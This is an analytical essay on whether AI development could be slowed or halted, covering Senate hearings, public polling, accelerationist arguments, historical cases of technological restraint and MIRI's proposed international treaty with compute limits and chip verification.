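Leach looked for the claim in six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped statements from 15 hours of recorded testimony by 21 witnesses into themes, and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies were building it in the service of American values.

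William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told the senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms are public and anyone can send software around the world instantly. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Both were talking about AI that already existed. Although nobody can withdraw a published algorithm, it may still be possible to delay the next generation of models, which companies haven't trained yet.

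Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, spoke most directly about a slowdown at a hearing where Bengio and Russell were witnesses. He acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen," because AI was in a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. This is close to the last step of the loop, in which people take the absence of rules as a reason to think that restraint will fail. As one of a hundred senators, Blumenthal could propose such rules himself. Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led him to treat legislation to slow AI as impossible. She adds that the belief makes legislators' jobs easier, since they don't have to solve problems they think nobody can prevent.

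But Blumenthal could also have been describing the gold rush to argue for more law enforcement. In September 2023, he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of the most advanced general AI to get a licence from an independent oversight body. Sam Altman had asked the subcommittee for a licensing agency that May. A body that can refuse a licence can delay a model, so Blumenthal evidently did not believe that government was powerless over AI, even though he doubted that a pause would happen. The licensing plan did not become law either, but his doubts about a pause do not explain why.

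Leach's quotations show how senators reasoned aloud, but not what they would have done had they thought a pause possible. She coded the statements herself, with no second reader to check her judgement, and she set out to find ideas about progress that serve the industry. The genie complicates her account of senators adopting the industry's ideas, because Booker mentioned it two hearings before Dally did. Industry was also less dominant among the witnesses than she suggests. She lists eight of the 21 as belonging to the technology industry alone, and another two, including Bengio, as belonging to both industry and academia.

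The other two beliefs she found offer a rival explanation. A senator who expects AI to cure cancer, or who wants American values to prevail over those of the Chinese Communist Party, has reason to oppose a slowdown even if it would be easy. For such a senator, the belief in inevitability may be a rationalisation of the kind Biggs suspected in Merton's example of segregated schools. Leach thinks the industry contradicts itself when its representatives call AI inevitable but also so fragile that strict rules might stunt it. The two claims can be consistent, however, if the industry fears that American rules would send AI development abroad. In that case the companies are claiming that no country can slow AI alone, and an international agreement would address that objection.

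### What the public wants

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Meindertsma described similar views in the spring of 2024, telling Clearer Thinking that about 70% of people in earlier surveys supported slowing AI and that supporters of an international ban on superintelligence outnumbered opponents by three to one.

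These figures count against one version of the political loop, in which hearing that AI is unstoppable makes people stop wanting an alternative. If that were happening, a majority would be unlikely to say that AI is going too fast. Any effect must come later, when people decide whether to write a letter or change their vote. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, suggested to Meindertsma that politicians ignore the polls because voters think about health care and schools day to day rather than AI. Meindertsma said Greenberg was probably right. People can want AI slowed and believe that it can be, but still care more about other issues, such as the price of insulin.

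These answers also don't measure how many people believe AI can be slowed, since someone can want a slowdown and think it impossible. A better survey would ask people whether they want AI slowed, whether they think it can be, and whether they have contacted a representative. If those who wanted a slowdown but thought it impossible were much less likely to have done so than those who thought it possible, that would give the first step of the loop some support. However, people who dislike politics might be both less likely to contact a representative and quicker to call a cause hopeless.

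A poll also cannot show that a slowdown would work. Most respondents have no special knowledge of chip supply or of what China would do, and majority support for a treaty does not make it enforceable. But public support can make it less politically risky for politicians to attempt a slowdown.

A mass movement against AI also carries some danger. One commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* passes on a warning that more skilful political operators could take it over. The example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to restrain the railroads and which the railroads may have ended up using to suppress competition. AI companies might similarly win an exemption for their own research while the law stopped everyone else's. PauseAI's organisers reply that a movement with one clear demand is harder to take over, and that public anger about AI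 is growing with or without them.

### Congress after September 2026

In September 2026, the same month company leaders called for pacing, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that it would criminalize some of today's AI. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

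Blumenthal had told two signatories of the pause letter that a pause would not happen, but three years later two members of Congress put one into a bill. The company leaders were not solely responsible for this, because Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez were already trying to halt the building of data centres in March. Elmore told WXXI that month that a halt could be a good stopgap, but that she knew of no likely presidential candidate promising to stop AI. She predicted that somebody would "cash in big" by making that promise.

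In the November midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on jobs lost to AI, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses of Congress. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI had decided few races, but that campaign groups favouring safety had done well and those funded by the industry had done badly. It also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though any bill would still need President Trump's signature.

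## Could AI be slowed if people believed it could?

The belief that nobody can slow AI passes Biggs's test of outcome only if AI would advance more slowly once company leaders, legislators and voters all stopped believing it. Accelerationists think AI wouldn't slow, or not for long, because the forces driving it do not depend on anyone's belief in them.

### The accelerationist case

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) calls the combination of technology and free markets the "techno-capital machine". He says falling prices leave people with money to spend and entrepreneurs invent new things to sell them, in a spiral that "never ends". He believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

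The online movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeals to physics. According to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a founding text from 2022, the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, and this tendency produces life, intelligence and capitalism. The movement aims to follow the "will of the universe". Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* quotes the movement's manifesto as saying that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped".

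Andreessen and the e/acc writers also admit that people can slow technology. Andreessen complains that bad ideas "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission in America, where President Nixon had called for 1,000 power plants by 2000. The e/acc writers object to heavy regulation because it "slows down progress". Their physics, even if right, concerns very long periods and has no bearing on whether a law could delay a model by three years. Their main argument, like Andreessen's, is that slowing AI would be harmful.

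Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, makes a better argument for inevitability. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, which will reach the bottom whatever barriers people put in its way. Their first evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues cite Merton, who also studied scientific discovery and thought such coincidences were the norm. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

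These examples are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had given up, Gray would have had a telephone at about the same time, and AI would likewise survive one company's withdrawal. But nobody was trying to stop Bell and Gray, so their case does not show what happens when governments restrict every inventor at once. Inventions also don't always follow once people have the means. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago answers that people can push carts themselves.

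The second part of Mechanize's argument is about incentives. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job. Barnett and colleagues say that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it has no substitute and offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They include advanced AI because a country without it would soon fall far behind. However, they accept that delay may be possible. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which would be pointless if effort made no difference to the date. Drago suspects that the talk of inevitability is a recruiting device. Mechanize could be sincere and still find such talk useful for recruiting, since a company may believe that a technology is coming and want to be the one that sells it.

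### Investment and Moore's law

Economic incentives depend partly on expectations. Investors pay for a data centre years before they know what its models can do or how much customers will pay for them, and they pay more if they expect rapid progress. The standard example is Moore's law. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip had doubled every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years. From the 1990s, the industry published roadmaps based on the trend, setting out what the makers of chips, machines and materials would need to have ready and when. Each company kept to the schedule because it expected its rivals to, and Moore came to describe his law as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

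The roadmaps worked because it was physically possible to shrink the chips and people wanted to buy them. When shrinking became harder, the doublings slowed, although the whole industry still wanted them. An expectation can therefore speed up progress that is already possible. Perhaps a slower schedule would have produced slower progress, but we can't rerun the chip industry's history to find out how much slower.

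Drago argues that early investment in AI depended even more on choice. Google published its transformer, the design behind today's language models, when it might have earned more by keeping it secret. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and donors who expected no return promised it a billion dollars. Most of its staff, he says, did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. Drago's conclusion that such decisions brought general AI decades closer is a guess. But these decisions do show that people built the early industry without the enormous revenues that now supposedly make AI unstoppable. Those revenues exist today, though, and would not disappear if investors stopped believing that AI progress was inevitable.

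Some opponents of a pause believe that AI progress is fragile. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November 2026, wolajacy (2026) argued that recent progress comes from a surge of investment that would be hard to restart. A crisis involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just alarmed investors. wolajacy thinks a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long collapse in funding, after which AI would advance only as chips gradually improved. The writer would rather accept a moderate risk of extinction than never have superintelligence.

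If wolajacy is right, people can slow AI, and the danger is that they will slow it too much. This is close to the opposite of Mechanize's view, so anyone who opposes a pause has to choose between them. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a stopped AI effort would stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. The history of AI gives some support to both wolajacy and Grace. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and it recovered both times, but only after years.

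### Technologies that people held back

In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because they feared creating a dangerous microbe. No one is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The technique proved extremely valuable, and within a few years bacteria were making human insulin. But only a few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and public money paid for most of the work. The biologists also gave up months of research, whereas AI companies would have to give up income and perhaps their lead.

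Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries outlawed human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. Countries have also been reluctant to allow heritable changes to the genes of human embryos. After He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, China sent him to prison. Grace finds it notable that countries hold back without any explicit agreement, even though she thinks such technology would make them more competitive. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades to bring an advantage, since a clone has to grow up. This is a serious difference from AI, which can earn its makers money within months.

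The ban on biological weapons did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans all such weapons, took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed the convention, but its secret programme had tens of thousands of staff, many of them at an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

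The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former sites in 1991 and saw that they weren't. Most other countries have kept to the ban, perhaps because these weapons are unpredictable and of limited military use. AI is far more useful, so more countries would probably break an unverified ban on it.

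Nuclear power was more valuable, but American utilities still cancelled many planned reactors in the 1970s and 1980s and then ordered no new ones for about three decades. Public opposition and stricter regulation were partly responsible, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but so were rising construction costs and slow growth in demand for electricity. France meanwhile built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity. The United States could use coal and gas instead, and France's reactors did not threaten its security, whereas many American officials think better AI in China would.

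Nuclear weapons have no close substitute, and Barnett and colleagues regard them as the real test of whether humanity can control a technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do, several of which built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American promises to defend allies helped persuade many other countries not to build them. These measures did little to limit the countries that were already ahead, and limiting the leaders would be the main purpose of a halt to AI. A bomb also requires uranium or plutonium, while anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it.

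### The race against a German bomb

The United States built the first atomic bomb in a race with a rival that had largely dropped out. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilárd, warning President Roosevelt that the discovery might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Germany had some of the best physicists in the world, and its army began a uranium project that autumn.

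Early in 1942, the German army concluded that its nuclear project could not produce a weapon soon enough to affect the war and gave up control of it. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, reached much the same conclusion in June after hearing from the physicist Werner Heisenberg. The Americans did not know this, and that summer their army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg indicating that Germany was not close to having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left soon afterwards. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and they tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

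Americans' mistaken belief that Germany was about to build an atomic bomb helped make a different belief true, that somebody would soon have one. Without the fear of Germany, the American government would probably not have spent so much so early on an unproven idea. But the project continued after Americans learned that the fear was mistaken, because the United States was still at war with Japan and had nearly finished the bomb. For AI, this suggests that correcting a false belief about China might do more good early in a race than late.

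Szilárd also tried to slow the Germans down by persuading physicists not to publish useful results. Grace suggests a similar system for AI, in which a journal would confirm that researchers had made a discovery and record who made it first, but release the details later.

### How both sides can claim history

Barnett and colleagues choose cases where restraint failed, such as Catholic monarchs' attempts to control the printing press and America's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. Grace lists cases where it worked, including genetically modified food, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the infection kills, by her estimate, 500,000 people a year worldwide. Both lists are mostly accurate, but neither is a fair sample. A technology abandoned early may look worthless because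 nobody found out what it could do, while one that spread looks inevitable.

Drago accuses Mechanize of making its claim impossible to refute. If people restrain a technology, Mechanize can say that the technology's advantages were not decisive, or that too little time has passed. Those who favour restraint can protect their view in a similar way, by counting any delay as a success, however short. To test either view fairly, researchers would have to list technologies before knowing what became of them, estimate how valuable each looked at the time, and then see how long restraint lasted. The five cases above are too few for that. Among them, restraint lasted longest for technologies that offered no quick advantage or had substitutes, which favours Mechanize's claim about incentives. But the cases also include real delays to valuable technologies, and slowing AI would require only a delay.

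### MIRI's proposed halt

Yudkowsky did not sign the 2023 pause letter, because he thought it asked for too little. In an essay for Time that March, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, holds that if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, it would probably be a catastrophe for everyone. On that view, one company stopping alone does not remove the danger if another carries on.

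In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty for a joint halt that would begin with the United States and China and last until AI development can proceed without the risk of disaster. Under the limits in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP (arithmetic operations) and get it approved, and the treaty would ban any run above 10²⁴. That ban would start at less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022, which was more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

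Inspectors cannot easily see software, so the plan relies on tracking chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Governments would track new chips from these factories and move existing ones into monitored buildings if they belonged to a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and, at a realistic speed, would need about five years to perform the forbidden 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not easily break the ban on its own.

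Under MIRI's proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run, and an international technical body could pause it. Members could demand inspections at short notice, protect whistleblowers and use their own spies. A building would have to close if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing. Martin and Kelly, who write independently of MIRI, also think that limits on frontier AI can be verified and audited (*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, 2026).

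Verification would affect the race by replacing guesses about a rival with evidence. A government that wanted to stop if its rival did could check that the rival had stopped. A country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving the treaty, so the other would have time to respond. However, inspectors could not persuade a government to stop if it thought AI was safe and wanted it whatever its rival did.

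Others think a company could start the process by itself. In November 2026, the writer Scott Alexander criticised campaigners who put most of their effort into getting companies to stop unilaterally, though he supports a global pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that people building something that might kill everyone should stop and tell others to stop too. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional pause, in which a leading company would stop its capabilities work, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals did not follow. This would test whether the rivals were racing only because they expected everyone else to. Irving admits that the company would have to judge its rivals' intentions from ambiguous evidence, which companies are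 not used to acting on.

### Objections to a halt

The limits on computing would weaken as researchers found ways to train AI with less of it. MIRI proposes letting the technical body lower the thresholds, and restricting research that would make general AI much more capable or reduce the computing needed to train it. The treaty would also restrict research on distributed training, which might let someone link many small clusters. But a few people with a modest computer can start developing a new method, so compliance with the research restrictions would be much harder to check than the number of chips. The restrictions would also give governments power over what scientists may study and publish. MIRI cites as precedent a 1946 American law that made certain nuclear research secret from the moment it existed.

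A country might also develop AI in secret, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons. A large AI project should be easier to find than a germ-weapons laboratory, since it needs a lot of electricity and thousands of specialised chips from very few suppliers. But the Soviet programme, Biopreparat, hid behind civilian research, and a data centre training a forbidden model may look from outside like one running a permitted model. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. Inspectors would therefore need to see what the chips were computing, and governments would be reluctant to give a rival that access.

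If someone cheats, MIRI's treaty would allow sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities. Such threats might deter a small country but would be dangerous to carry out against a nuclear power. The treaty's executive council would act by unanimous consent, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could presumably block a finding against itself. The other could then do little except leave and resume building AI, though fear of that might keep both in the treaty. MIRI argues that states that understood the danger of AI might attack one another's projects even without a treaty, and that a treaty would give them other options first.

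A halt might also last longer than the reasons for it. MIRI's draft provides for a review every three years and would still allow AI for narrow purposes such as medical diagnosis, which would save some of the lives Andreessen worries about. But both countries would have to agree to lift the ban, and one that feared losing the next race could refuse. The other could still withdraw with a year's notice, but during that year the treaty would let the council take steps to ensure that the withdrawing country could not build superintelligence, so leaving would not by itself free it to do so.
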